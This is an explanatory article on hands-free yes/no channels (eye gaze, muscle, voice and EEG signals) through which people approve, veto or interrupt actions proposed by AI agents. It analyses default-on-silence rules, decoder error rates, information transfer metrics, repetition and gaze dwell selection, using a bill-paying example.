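# Hands-free yes-or-no channels for human control of AI actions: gaze, muscle, voice and brain signals

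## What a hands-free yes or no has to do

A hands-free yes-or-no channel lets a person approve or block what a computer system proposes without touching a key, screen or button. The person answers with a look, a nod, a word, a muscle twitch or a pattern of brain activity, and software interprets the recorded signal as yes or no. Such channels matter more as AI agents spread. An agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for its user with tools such as a web browser, a mail account or a banking service. Because an agent can act as well as reply, its user needs some way to stop it.

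Suppose an AI agent handles the bills of a woman who cannot move her arms after a spinal injury. It finds a plumber's invoice in her mail and fills in a bank transfer for 480 euros. Before the agent submits the transfer, she must be able to allow or stop it without pressing anything. A man who spends ten minutes kneading dough has the same problem if his agent asks for a decision during that time.

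Research prototypes already come close to this case. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs on Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. In its leading example, the wearer holds a product, asks aloud about its reviews and price, and tells the agent to add it to the Amazon cart if they look good. The agent recognises the product through the camera, works through the shop's website on its own and reports by voice when it has finished. Adding a product to the cart is one step short of buying it, but the report comes too late for the wearer to approve the action first. When four of the researchers wore the system in daily life, shopping made up 19% of their 555 spoken interactions.

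### From the proposal to the action

Five steps lie between the agent's proposal and the payment: the system shows the proposal, the person judges it, her body or brain gives a signal, a decoder reads the signal, and a gate acts on the reading.

The woman needs to see or hear the payee, the amount and the reason for the payment. The agent must also connect the proposal to the right situation. According to the survey *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), execution on smart glasses begins with this step, before the agent calls any tool, because the target may be a physical object, a spoken request or something remembered. If the agent has picked up last year's invoice and the display shows only "Pay the plumber?", her yes authorizes a payment she never considered. The survey also calls for concise confirmations, which makes it harder to show every detail.

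Then she judges the proposal, checking whether the plumber came and whether the price was 480 euros. This takes attention, and time that no sensor can shorten. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so she can't answer "yes, but from the other account" and has to refuse and wait for a better proposal.

To answer, the user turns her eyes to a target, tilts her head, tenses a muscle or changes her brain activity, and a sensor records it. A camera or microphone is enough for some signals, but others need electrodes. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles and can register a contraction too small to move a limb. Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, without surgery.

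The decoder is the program that turns the sensor recording into an answer such as yes, no or nothing. "Nothing" should be its usual output, since the woman spends most of her day not answering questions. A system that turns recorded brain activity into commands is called a brain-computer interface (BCI). *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a BCI's work into stages: the system records the signal, cleans it, extracts the informative patterns, translates them into a command, and operates the device while giving the user feedback. Cleaning matters for safety because muscle movements and electrical noise contaminate brain recordings, and if they remain in the later stages, the device may carry out a command the user never intended.

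The last part is the gate, ordinary software that releases the payment or holds it back. It receives only the decoder's output, so it cannot distinguish a considered yes from a clenched jaw that was decoded as a yes. This is why Chen and colleagues emphasize feedback, which shows the user how the system has interpreted her and lets her correct it. For a payment, feedback helps only if she can make the correction before the money leaves.

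### Approval gates, veto windows and interrupts

Under an **approval gate**, a proposed action runs only after the person says yes. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, a documentation page for agent developers, describes a typical gate. Before the agent uses a tool, the software checks whether the tool is on a list of allowed or trusted tools. If it isn't, the agent pauses until a human approves the call, and a refusal cancels it. A similar gate would fit into VisionClaw, where an app on the wearer's phone intercepts every tool call and forwards it to the software that executes it.

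With a **veto window**, the system announces an action and runs it unless the person blocks it within a limited time. AI Design Patterns' *Time-Delayed Execution*, an unsigned page in a catalogue of interface designs, describes countdowns of five seconds, thirty seconds or several minutes before an agent sends an email or charges a payment, with a single click to cancel. The page rates this as often more trustworthy than a confirmation box because it does not interrupt the user. That may be true for people using a mouse, but the woman in the example has to hear the announcement, judge it and produce her signal, and the decoder has to recognise it, all before the countdown ends. The window must therefore be at least as long as the latency, the time from the event the person reacts to until the system acts on the answer, or she cannot block the action.

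An **interrupt** is a signal that stops or reverses an action already under way. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe a fully autonomous agent whose user can read its activity logs but can control it only with an emergency switch that shuts off everything. Interrupts suit long actions, such as a robot arm moving or an agent working through a website. A bank transfer leaves almost no time for an interrupt, and getting the money back may depend on the bank and the recipient.

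The approval gate and the veto window are adjacent levels on a scale much older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and set out ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the list in the form later writers usually copy. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts automatically. At level seven, it acts and then informs the human. The interrupt is not a separate level, since a stop button can accompany any level at which the computer acts.

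The scale is still in use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' in-house agents by risk, traces the idea of graded autonomy back to it. The framework adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action, and can specify in advance which actions those are. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The same bill-paying agent could wait for approval of every transfer but sort the mail without asking. They concede that an agent may have trouble identifying consequential actions. If it misses one and doesn't ask, the user has no chance to answer, however good the hands-free channel is.

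Shneiderman, a persistent critic of the scale, objects in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a single line from human to computer makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. He notes that Sheridan himself later remarked with some concern that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The payment case supports the objection, because the agent can find the invoice, compare it with the quote and fill in the form without help while the woman keeps complete control over whether the money is sent. Parasuraman and colleagues had already partly addressed this problem by separating four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and executing the decision. Approval gates and veto windows control the step from decision to execution and don't determine how far the other functions are automated.

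### Four outcomes, and what silence does to them

Compare what the woman wants with what the gate does. If she wants the payment and it goes, the result is a right yes. If she does not want it and it stops, that is a right no. A false yes is a payment that goes although she would have stopped it, and a false no is a payment that stops although she would have allowed it. (A right yes can still be a bad decision: she may have misread the invoice, and the channel will deliver her mistake faithfully.)

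A false yes is usually more dangerous than a false no, because it costs money rather than causing a delay. Both errors can arise when the decoder misses a signal that she gave or registers one that she did not give, which is called an accidental activation. What each mistake leads to depends on the default on silence, meaning what the system does when it detects no answer. The table assumes that the approval gate checks only for a yes and the veto window only for a no.

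| Decoder's mistake | Approval gate: silence means hold | Veto window: silence means proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Misses her signal | Her yes goes unheard and the payment waits: a false no | Her no goes unheard and the payment leaves: a false yes |
| Registers a signal she did not give | The payment leaves without her permission: a false yes | A payment she accepts stops: a false no |

The same decoder can therefore be safe under one rule and dangerous under the other. An approval gate needs a decoder that registers an answer only on strong evidence, while a veto window needs one that catches the faintest sign of refusal, even if that causes needless stops. If an engineer moves a working decoder from an approval gate to a veto window without retuning it, missed answers that were harmless at the gate become dangerous, because the action goes ahead when a refusal is missed.

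Besides a missed signal, silence can mean that the electrode has slipped, the battery has died or the woman has fallen asleep. An approval gate then holds every payment, while a veto window lets every payment go out. Temporal, which makes software for long-running computer processes, documents an agent that can wait hours or days for a human decision on proposals it classes as risky. If a time limit passes without a decision, the agent cancels the action.

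When a channel carries both a yes and a no, such as a nod and a shake of the head, the decoder can also mistake one for the other. If it mistakes a no for a yes, the payment goes through under either rule.

Holding an action can also cause harm. A held payment may miss an insurance premium's midnight deadline, and a robot arm that halts with a cup of hot tea above its user's lap leaves her at risk of a burn. Shneiderman points to devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which have to act too fast for a human to intervene. The choice of default has to depend on how much harm each error would do for the action at hand.

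### Signals people send and signals they give off

A deliberate signal is one that the person produces in order to answer. For example, she keeps looking at the word "yes", tenses her cheek, or imagines moving her hand because she has learned that the decoder responds to it. An involuntary signal is a bodily or brain response that the system treats as an answer although she did not produce it on purpose. One example is the error-related potential, a brain response that occurs after a person notices an error. When she notices that the agent has shown the wrong amount, her EEG changes before she acts.

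A signal from the eyes, head or voice may or may not be meant as a command. A person may look at a button because she wants to press it or because she is reading its label. She may nod at the agent or at someone who has just walked in. *Sensible Agent* (Lee, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a study of assistants in augmented-reality headsets, distinguishes explicit commands from sounds such as "mm-hm" and "oh", which can reveal agreement or surprise even when the speaker doesn't mean to instruct a machine.

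Involuntary signals are attractive because they take no effort, but the user cannot withhold them. Chen and colleagues describe a tutoring program that estimates from EEG how engaged a learner is and adjusts the difficulty of its material to match. If the estimate is wrong, the lesson is too easy for a while. A payment agent that treated interest or recognition as consent would have paid the plumber just because the woman was attentive. Permission is something a person gives, so a response she cannot help is a poor sign of it. It is much easier to justify using the same response to make the agent stop and ask again, because a mistake would then usually cause a delay at worst.

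### Who needs such a channel

People with severe paralysis have the greatest need for a hands-free channel. Some have locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but can move almost nothing, often only the eyes. Chen and colleagues list restoring communication for such patients among the main uses of brain-computer interfaces. A hands-free channel may be the only one these patients have, so someone who cannot reach for a phone to cancel a wrong payment has to cancel it through the same decoder that just misread her signal.

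Many more people can use their hands but are carrying shopping, wearing gloves, cooking or holding a child. Even walking can slow hand input. Lee and colleagues cite research in which people on the move took significantly longer to make the pinching gesture that headsets use as a click. These users can tolerate a weaker channel because they can free their hands when a proposal looks serious.

Wearers of smart glasses and headsets have no keyboard in front of them, even when their hands are free. VisionClaw relies on speech instead, but six of the twelve participants in a workshop that Lee and colleagues held at Google mentioned public places where talking to a machine would be awkward. Lee and colleagues' prototype therefore uses sensor data, such as noise and whether the user's hands are free, to choose how to ask questions and receive answers. Users can nod instead of speaking. The ten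 people who tried the prototype found it took less effort than an assistant they had to address by voice.

How often an agent should ask will differ between these groups. The survey *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) proposes that an agent on smart glasses choose between abstaining, prompting, clarifying, confirming and acting, with thresholds based on its uncertainty, the burden on the user, the phase of the task and the consequences of failure. A nod takes the cook almost no effort, but a person who answers by holding her gaze on a target or concentrating on an imagined movement has to work at each answer. If the agent asks her about every bus ticket, she will be tired by the time it asks about the plumber's invoice.

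## Bits, errors and rare vetoes

A person who has to work at each answer needs those answers to be useful. How useful they are depends on how accurately and quickly the channel carries them, and on how often she would say no.

### How many bits an answer carries

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If the woman in the plumber example says yes as often as no and the decoder never errs, each of her answers delivers one bit. An imperfect decoder delivers less, because its output leaves some doubt about what she meant. Mutual information measures how much the output Y reveals about her intention X:

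I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H is entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the decoder's output. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains when her intention is known, so it comes only from the decoder's errors.

Suppose the decoder reads a yes and a no equally well, each with accuracy A. Half of her answers are yes, so half of the outputs are yes too, and H(Y) is one bit. Once her intention is fixed, the output is right with probability A and wrong with probability 1 − A. The uncertainty of such a two-way outcome is the binary entropy:

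H(A) = −A log₂ A − (1 − A) log₂(1 − A)

The channel delivers 1 − H(A) bits per answer. At 90% accuracy, H(A) is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469, so each answer carries 0.531 bit.

Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, carry out the same derivation for any number of choices N:

log₂ N + A log₂ A + (1 − A) log₂[(1 − A)/(N − 1)]

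With N = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − H(A). BCI researchers call it Wolpaw's formula, after Jonathan Wolpaw, whose group popularized it from 1998 on. But *Brain/computer interface (BCI) operation* (McFarland, Sarnacki and Wolpaw, 2003) credits it to Pierce (1980). Dividing the result by the time per answer gives the information transfer rate.

| Accuracy | Bits per answer | Bits per minute, 1 s per answer | 3 s per answer | 10 s per answer |
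|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 31.9 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 42.8 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 55.2 | 18.4 | 5.5 |

A yes-or-no channel that is right 70% of the time conveys only about an eighth of a bit per answer, since a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 90% more than quadruples the information it carries.

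The seconds in the table have to cover the whole exchange. McFarland and colleagues trained eight adults, two of them wheelchair users, to steer a cursor up or down by changing the strength of a rhythm in their EEG. The cursor crossed the screen in two seconds, but a full trial took 5.5 seconds because the target appeared one second before the cursor moved, and the crossing was followed by 1.5 seconds of feedback and a one-second gap. Even a perfect user could therefore send no more than 10.9 bits per minute with two targets. The eight users achieved between 0.70 and 8.85 bits per minute, which by the formula corresponds to accuracies of roughly 65% and 97%. All of them had practised for months, so the spread between users matters as much as the average.

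Six of the eight users did best with four targets instead of two, and the fastest user reached 17 bits per minute with four. A yes-or-no question has only two targets, so even a skilled user loses that gain.

### What the rate leaves out

Schlögl, Kronegg and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation Criteria for BCI Research*, explain that Wolpaw's formula assumes a given number of choices, that the user makes each choice equally often, that the decoder recognises each one equally well, and that every wrong output is equally likely. They judge that real systems rarely meet these conditions. A two-choice system always meets the last one, because there is only one way to be wrong, but the other conditions still apply. Arslan and Sinha (2023), in *Information Transfer Rate in BCIs*, object that the usual calculation also treats the channel as memoryless and stationary. Users tire and electrodes loosen,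 so one error makes the next more likely and accuracy changes over the day.

Breaking one of the formula's conditions does not always change the result much. Schlögl and colleagues analysed 420 trials from a 2005 competition in which a decoder had to tell four classes apart. The formula gives 0.88 bits per trial based on the decoder's overall accuracy of 77.6%. The exact calculation gives 0.92 bits, using the confusion matrix, a table that compares what the user intended with what the decoder output. The two results are close partly because the organisers included each class exactly 105 times. In real use, nothing ensures that a person will have reason to refuse a payment as often as to approve one.

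A second complaint is that the bit rate favours speed over accuracy. In the table above, a channel that is 90% accurate in three seconds scores 10.6 bits per minute, and one that is 99% accurate in ten seconds scores 5.5. The first makes ten times as many errors per answer but gets nearly double the score. Jiménez and Rodríguez (2026), in *A Methodological Framework for Explicit Control of the Speed–Accuracy Trade-off*, examined this bias on public EEG recordings from 63 people. Systems that they tuned to maximise the bit rate stopped early and made more errors. In the recordings of eight people who had each attended to one of six visual stimuli, about 40% of the rate-tuned results fell below 80% accuracy, compared with about 10% when the tuning gave three quarters of the weight to preserving accuracy. They consider the bit rate suitable for spelling programs but less so for wheelchairs,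 where an error can hurt someone. McFarland and colleagues had seen the same tension in live use. When seven of their users tried cursor crossings of one to four seconds, average accuracy kept rising up to four seconds, but the bit rate peaked at three.

The rate also leaves out the work of correcting errors. *World's fastest brain-computer interface*, a study of an EEG speller, criticizes the rate because a typist who gets a wrong letter has to delete it and try again. A better measure is correct letters per minute, 60 × (2A − 1)/T, where A is accuracy and T is seconds per selection. This is zero at 50% accuracy because every right letter is offset by a deletion. Wolpaw's formula would still give a 32-symbol speller 1.5 bits per selection at that accuracy, although its user would on average make no progress. In *The Utility Metric*, Dal Seno, Matteucci and Mainardi (2010) based a measure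 on the benefit a user gets from the system. In their simulations of a speller, with and without automatic error correction, it predicted performance better than the information transfer rate did. A bank transfer may be irreversible, so the harm from its errors needs to be counted separately.

Jayalath and colleagues add that a channel's usefulness depends on how much of what a person wants to say it can express. In their example, a user may want any of 1,000 equally likely words. A decoder that reads 50 of them perfectly delivers 0.28 bits per intended word, while one that reads all 1,000 with 50% accuracy delivers 3.98 bits. The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no channel. If the woman would rather amend a fifth of the agent's proposals than accept or refuse them, a perfect two-answer channel delivers at most 0.8 bits per proposal.

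*Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* points out that the formula's assumptions greatly reduce the amount of data needed, which may explain why it is still used despite these problems. An experimenter needs only the accuracy, the number of choices and the time per choice, and can get all three in an afternoon. A full confusion matrix takes much longer to fill, especially when one of its rows describes a rare event.

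### When nearly every proposal is acceptable

A competent agent makes few proposals that its user would refuse. Suppose the woman would block one in a hundred, so the base rate, p, is 1%. Her channel flags 75% of the actions she would block (the hit rate, t) and 5% of the actions she finds acceptable (the false-alarm rate, f), and every flag blocks the action. *When a brain interface should undo a command*, a newsletter article (BCI, Decoded, 2026), uses the same two rates because they resemble those in *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, a study with electrodes inside the skull. Over 10,000 proposals, the expected counts are as follows.

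| | Channel blocks it | Channel lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would block it | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| She would accept it | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 570 | 9,430 | 10,000 |

Only 75 of the 570 blocks (13%) are correct, because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to 99 times as many proposals as the 75% hit rate. A flag is 15 times as likely for a bad proposal as for a good one, so it raises the odds that a proposal is bad from 1:99 to 15:99, and the block is still probably a mistake.

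The channel still cuts the unwanted payments from 100 to 25, and the share of outgoing payments that she would have refused falls from one in 100 to one in 377. But it interrupts her 495 times.

She communicates only about 0.024 bit per proposal, which is the difference between H(Y) and the noise term in the general expression for mutual information. The channel flags 5.7% of all proposals, so H(Y) is the binary entropy of 0.057, or 0.315 bit. The noise term, averaged over the two kinds of proposal, is 0.01 × H(0.75) + 0.99 × H(0.05) = 0.292 bit. Even a perfect channel could deliver no more than 0.081 bit per proposal, the entropy of a one-in-a-hundred event, because a predictable answer carries very little information.

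The same decoder makes the right decision on 75 + 9,405 of the 10,000 proposals, an accuracy of 94.8%. Wolpaw's formula converts that to 0.71 bit, nearly thirty times too much. A disconnected sensor never flags anything, so it is right about the 99% of proposals that are acceptable, and the formula gives it 0.92 bit even though it conveys no information.

Schlögl and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa as one protection against this. Kappa takes the share of correct decisions, subtracts the share that chance alone would produce given how often each answer occurs, and divides by the largest possible improvement over chance. A perfect decoder scores 1, the disconnected sensor scores 0, and the decoder in the example scores 0.21. Kappa shows when the base rate inflates a decoder's accuracy, but it combines misses and false alarms into one figure, so a designer also needs to know t and f separately.

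The hit rate is the harder of the two to estimate. At a base rate of 1%, it takes about 2,000 real proposals to collect 20 that the user would refuse. If the channel catches 15 of those 20, the estimate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 89%. A laboratory test can present more bad proposals, but people who expect an error every few seconds may respond differently from people who meet one a month.

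### When a veto does more good than harm

Some actions have only two possible outcomes, and reversing one produces the other. A cursor moves left or right, and a system that detects an error can send it the other way. BCI, Decoded counts the errors that remain after such automatic reversal:

remaining errors = p × (1 − t) + (1 − p) × f

The first part consists of errors that the detector misses, and the second of correct actions that it spoils. Reversal helps if the total is smaller than p, the share of errors without it. Subtracting p × (1 − t) from both sides leaves (1 − p) × f < p × t, and rearranging for p gives the break-even rule:

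p > f/(t + f)

With t = 75% and f = 5%, the boundary is 0.05/0.80 = 6.25%. If the original interface gets 10% of its actions wrong, reversal reduces the errors in 10,000 actions from 1,000 to 700. At a 1% error rate, it raises them from 100 to 520. At exactly 6.25%, half of the detector's flags are right, and automatically swapping one outcome for the other reduces errors only if more than half are right.

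The calculation relies on every reversal working, on speed being irrelevant and on all errors costing the same. The last condition plainly fails for payments, where a wrong block usually means only a delay. The comparison therefore has to include costs. Let the harm be what the user loses when an unwanted action goes through, and let the cost of a wrong block be what she loses when an acceptable action stops. A veto channel pays, compared with having none, if

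p × t × harm > (1 − p) × f × cost of a wrong block

In the example, the channel prevents 75 harms and causes 495 wrong blocks, so each harm must be more than 495/75 = 6.6 times as bad as a wrong block for the channel to be worthwhile. If the woman values the effort of dealing with a wrong block at five euros, the channel is worthwhile for payments where a mistake would lose her more than 33 euros. The plumber's 480 euros are well above that, and a three-euro bus ticket is well below. When a harm and a wrong block are equally bad, the second rule reduces to the first.

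| Base rate p | Share of blocks that are right | Harm must exceed the cost of a wrong block by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 66.6 |
| 1% | 13% | 6.6 |
| 6.25% | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 63% | 0.6 |

All four rows describe the same channel, with t = 75% and f = 5%. As an agent improves, its base rate of mistakes falls and the channel becomes harder to justify, unless the remaining mistakes are the serious ones. They may well be, since an agent that no longer chooses the wrong bus may still pay a forged invoice.

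A designer can improve the balance by raising the decoder's threshold, but this also loses hits. Even if the hit rate stayed at 75% at a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.76% before half of the blocks were right. Changing which proposals the channel applies to is often easier. Suppose a simple rule, such as "only payments to new recipients", selects 1,000 of the 10,000 proposals, and these contain 90 of the 100 bad ones. The base rate among them is 9%. The same channel then makes about 68 correct blocks and 46 wrong ones, compared with 75 and 495 before. However, she never gets to decide on the other ten bad proposals, and the decoder still misses 22 or 23 of the 90.

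### Asking again

Repeating a question is the oldest remedy for a noisy channel. If three answers are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

With five answers the figure is 99.1%. Weak channels gain much less: at 70% accuracy, three answers reach 78% and five reach 84%.

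At three seconds an answer, five answers take 15 seconds. *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* describes the same slowdown in EEG spellers, where noise forces the system to average several presentations for each selection. Repetition looks worse when measured only by information transfer rate, which falls from 10.6 bits per minute for a single answer that is 90% accurate to 5.4 for the majority of three and 3.7 for the majority of five. But errors also fall, from 100 in 1,000 to 28 and then to 9. For someone who makes a few payments a day, the added accuracy is well worth the extra seconds.

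Repetition adds even less work when vetoes are rare, because the system has to repeat the question only after a flag. If it blocks an action only when a second, independent reading also flags it, the hit rate becomes 0.75² = 56% and the false-alarm rate 0.05² = 0.25%. In 10,000 proposals, correct blocks fall from 75 to 56, but wrong blocks fall from 495 to about 25, and only 570 proposals need a second reading. Blocking when either of two readings flags the action instead raises correct blocks to 94 and wrong blocks to 965. Which version is better depends on the harm and the cost from the previous rule.

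These figures hold only if errors are independent, and real errors tend to have lasting causes. A channel might have a 10% error rate, with half the errors coming from a fault that lasts through the whole exchange, such as a slipped electrode that inverts every reading. The majority of three answers is then right 94.2% of the time instead of 97.2%, and more repetition cannot raise that above 95%. Similarly, if the woman has misread the invoice, she will give the same wrong answer all five times.

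The cursor system in *EEG-based communication* (Wolpaw, Ramoser and colleagues, 1998) subtracted a continually updated baseline from the user's EEG signal. The baseline never tracked the EEG perfectly, so the cursor could drift upwards for a while whatever the user wanted. The study therefore required two trials before accepting an outcome, and compared two ways of pairing them. If both trials are in the same direction, the drift biases them alike. If one is upward and the other downward, drift that helps one hinders the other, and a pair that disagrees produces no outcome. Accuracy was far higher for opposite pairs than for same-direction pairs, and even exceeded the prediction from single trials. An agent could similarly ask "Shall I pay?" and then "Shall I cancel?", so that a person who wants the payment has to give two different signals. If the decoder is stuck on yes, the two answers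 conflict and the agent holds the payment.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

A fixed number of repetitions wastes time on easy cases. If the first two of three answers agree, the third cannot change the majority, and skipping it reduces the average from 3 answers to 2.18 without changing any decision. A sequential test extends this idea. After each piece of evidence, the system either decides or asks for more.

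The system keeps a running tally of the odds that the user means yes. In this example, yes and no start equally likely and each answer is 90% accurate. A yes output is nine times as likely if the user means yes as if they mean no, so each yes multiplies the odds by nine and each no divides them by nine. One yes gives 9 to 1, a second gives 81 to 1, and a no then brings the odds back to 9 to 1. The designer sets an upper limit at which the system accepts a yes and a lower limit at which it accepts a no. With limits at 81 to 1 either way, the system stops when one answer leads by two, is right 98.8% of the time and needs 2.44 answers on average. Raising the limits to require a lead of three increases accuracy to 99.86% with an average of 3.7 answers, while always taking five answers gives 99.1%.

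The two limits can be at different distances from the starting odds. A gate that should rarely release an unwanted payment can require a long run of evidence for yes but accept a no at the first sign. Some exchanges will never reach either limit, so the test also needs a maximum length, after which the decoder abstains (gives no answer) and the default on silence applies. The starting odds can be even or reflect how often the user says yes, which builds a prior expectation into the decoder. If the odds of a veto start at 1 to 99, then with the hit and false-alarm rates used earlier, one flag raises them to 15 to 99 and a second to 225 to 99, a 69% probability that the woman wants the action stopped. A third flag raises that probability to 97%. Correlated errors inflate these odds, as they do a majority vote, because the system counts several flags caused by one slipped electrode as independent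 evidence.

Jiménez and Rodríguez compared three stopping rules on their recordings. The first always stopped after a set number of repetitions, the second stopped when the accumulated evidence passed a threshold, and the third stopped when a statistical test found a significant difference between the brain's responses to target and non-target stimuli. The rules differed fairly little from each other. What mattered more was the goal for which the researchers had tuned them. They defined Gain as the share of repetitions that early stopping saves and Conservation as the share of the full-length accuracy that it keeps, and tuned each system to maximise

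α × Gain + (1 − α) × Conservation

Raising α makes decisions faster but less reliable, without any change to the trained classifier. Systems tuned for the information transfer rate behaved most like those with α well above 0.5, around 0.7 to 0.8 in two of the three test conditions. A designer who tunes a payment channel for bits per minute has therefore chosen a stopping rule that favors speed over reliability, perhaps without knowing it. The evidence comes from replayed recordings, so it doesn't show how users would react to waiting longer for some answers than for others.

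### Decoders that never stop listening

The decoders discussed so far read an answer after a question. A stop signal that has to work at any moment needs a decoder that runs continuously, and the longer it runs, the more chances it has to make an error. If it checked one-second windows and wrongly detected a signal in 0.1% of them, it would produce 3.6 accidental activations an hour, or about 58 in a 16-hour waking day. Reducing that to one a day would require a false-positive rate of about 0.0017% per window.

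The same false-positive percentage means more errors per hour when the window is shorter. McFarland and colleagues' cursor system produced a new reading every 100 milliseconds. At that pace, the same 0.1% would amount to 36 false readings an hour, although many would come in bursts that a user would experience as one event. Schlögl and colleagues give an extreme example in which a 100-second recording has 200 samples per second and contains 20 events, and a detector fires 20 times, ten of them wrongly. Ten errors in 20,000 samples make a false-positive rate of only 0.05%, even though half the activations are wrong and the accidental ones occur at a rate of 360 an hour.

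Another measure, the HF-difference, subtracts the share of detections that are false from the share of events that the detector detects. In this case both are 50%, so the score is zero. The HF-difference ignores elapsed time, so five events in ten seconds and five in ten minutes can have the same score. For a channel that is always on, the informative figures are the share of intended signals it detects and the number of accidental activations per hour, measured while the user eats, talks and watches television.

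Limiting when the decoder runs often helps more than improving it. With the same 0.1% chance of an accidental answer per window, running it for only ten seconds after each proposal gives about a 1% chance per proposal. At 20 proposals a day, that is one accidental answer every five days instead of 58 a day. Approval gates and veto windows both allow this because the decoder is needed only after the agent asks a question. An interrupt needs the decoder for as long as the action runs. During a five-minute task, the channel in the example has a 26% chance of stopping the agent by accident, which is tolerable if the agent can resume where it left off but wastes work if it has to start over.

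Requiring a signal in two successive windows would reduce the rate of false stops from one in a thousand to one in a million if the errors were independent. The real improvement is smaller because a cough or a mouthful of food can easily last two seconds. The user also has to hold every genuine stop signal for twice as long while the action continues.

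## Answering with the eyes

A spinal injury that paralyses the arms usually leaves eye movement intact, because the nerves that control the eyes leave the brain above the spinal cord. The woman in the plumber example could therefore answer her agent by looking at the word "yes" or "no". Several headsets now contain eye trackers, and recent iPhones have an option to select items by gaze, according to *Investigating the Effect of Encumbrance on Gaze- and Touch-based Target Acquisition* (Namnakani, Williamson and colleagues, 2025).

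### How an eye tracker estimates gaze

Most eye trackers film the eye with a small camera while infrared light shines on it. In each image, software finds the centre of the pupil and the glint, a bright reflection of the light on the cornea. When the eye turns, the pupil moves much more than the glint does, so the offset between them indicates where the eye is pointing. The tracker needs calibration to convert that offset into a position on the screen. The user looks at a few known points, often five or nine, and the software fits a formula that links each measurement to its point. Phone software may have only ordinary colour images to work from. Namnakani and colleagues used a program that estimates gaze from such images, taken by an iPhone's front camera, 30 times a second.

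Researchers express a tracker's error as an angle, because the same angular error covers more of the screen when the screen is farther away. In good conditions, a desktop tracker is typically off by half a degree to one degree. Headset trackers tend to do somewhat worse, and phone cameras can be off by several degrees. A target that covers an angle θ at a distance d has the width

w = 2d × tan(θ/2)

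One degree of visual angle covers about 1 cm on a monitor 60 cm away. Namnakani and colleagues made their phone targets 4° wide, or 2.1 cm at their assumed viewing distance of 30 cm. People on the move may hold a phone as far as 40 cm away, where the same target covers only 3°.

A yes-or-no question needs only two targets, so they can be large and far apart. Suppose each is 4° wide and their centres are 12° apart. If the woman looks at the centre of "yes", a sideways error of up to 2° leaves the measured point on the target. An error between 2° and 10° puts it on an empty part of the screen, where the system registers nothing. Only an error of more than 10° could put it on "no". Because of the gap, most tracking errors produce no answer, and an approval gate holds the action when it receives no answer. If the two targets touched, any error of more than 2° in the wrong direction would produce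 the opposite answer.

### Looking is not approving

Even an accurate eye tracker can't detect why a user is looking at something. Robert Jacob called this the Midas touch problem in 1990, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold. Shishkin, Nuzhdin and colleagues (2016) explain in *EEG Negativity in Fixations Used for Gaze-Based Control* that the eye movements people use to give commands resemble those they make when they are just viewing, so an interface that acts on gaze alone issues commands wherever the user looks.

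The usual remedy is **dwell selection**, which requires the user to keep looking at a target for a set time. Shishkin and colleagues' experiment shows that a longer dwell time would prevent most accidental selections. Eight people used their gaze to move coloured balls around a board in a puzzle game. Each move required looking at a button beside the board, then at a ball, then at an empty cell. Gaze had no effect on the board until the player had looked at the button, so the researchers could count long looks that were not commands. In four games of at most five minutes each, players averaged 159 such looks lasting half a second or more. In another four games, they averaged 11 lasting a full second or more. Without the button, a half-second dwell would have caused about eight accidental selections a minute, and a one-second dwell about one every two minutes.

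Players made about 150 moves with the half-second threshold and about 120 with the one-second threshold. The longer dwell reduced moves by a fifth and cut accidental looks roughly fifteenfold. That is a good tradeoff for anyone approving payments, but someone who types with her eyes all day might choose differently, since she would wait an extra half-second for every letter.

Answering by dwell takes longer than the dwell threshold, even when the threshold is short. Namnakani and colleagues had 24 people select targets on a phone while walking, with and without a shopping bag in each hand. With a dwell of 500 milliseconds, a selection took 1.77 seconds on average, compared with about 0.9 seconds by touch. The rest of the time was spent noticing the target, moving the eyes to it and starting again when the gaze estimate strayed outside it. Bags slowed touch input but made little difference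 to gaze when a red outline marked the phone's estimate of which target the person was looking at. Without the outline, the statistical evidence suggested more gaze errors when people carried bags. The outline would help the woman too, because it would let her look away before the dwell is complete. Participants preferred gaze when they were carrying bags and touch when they were not.

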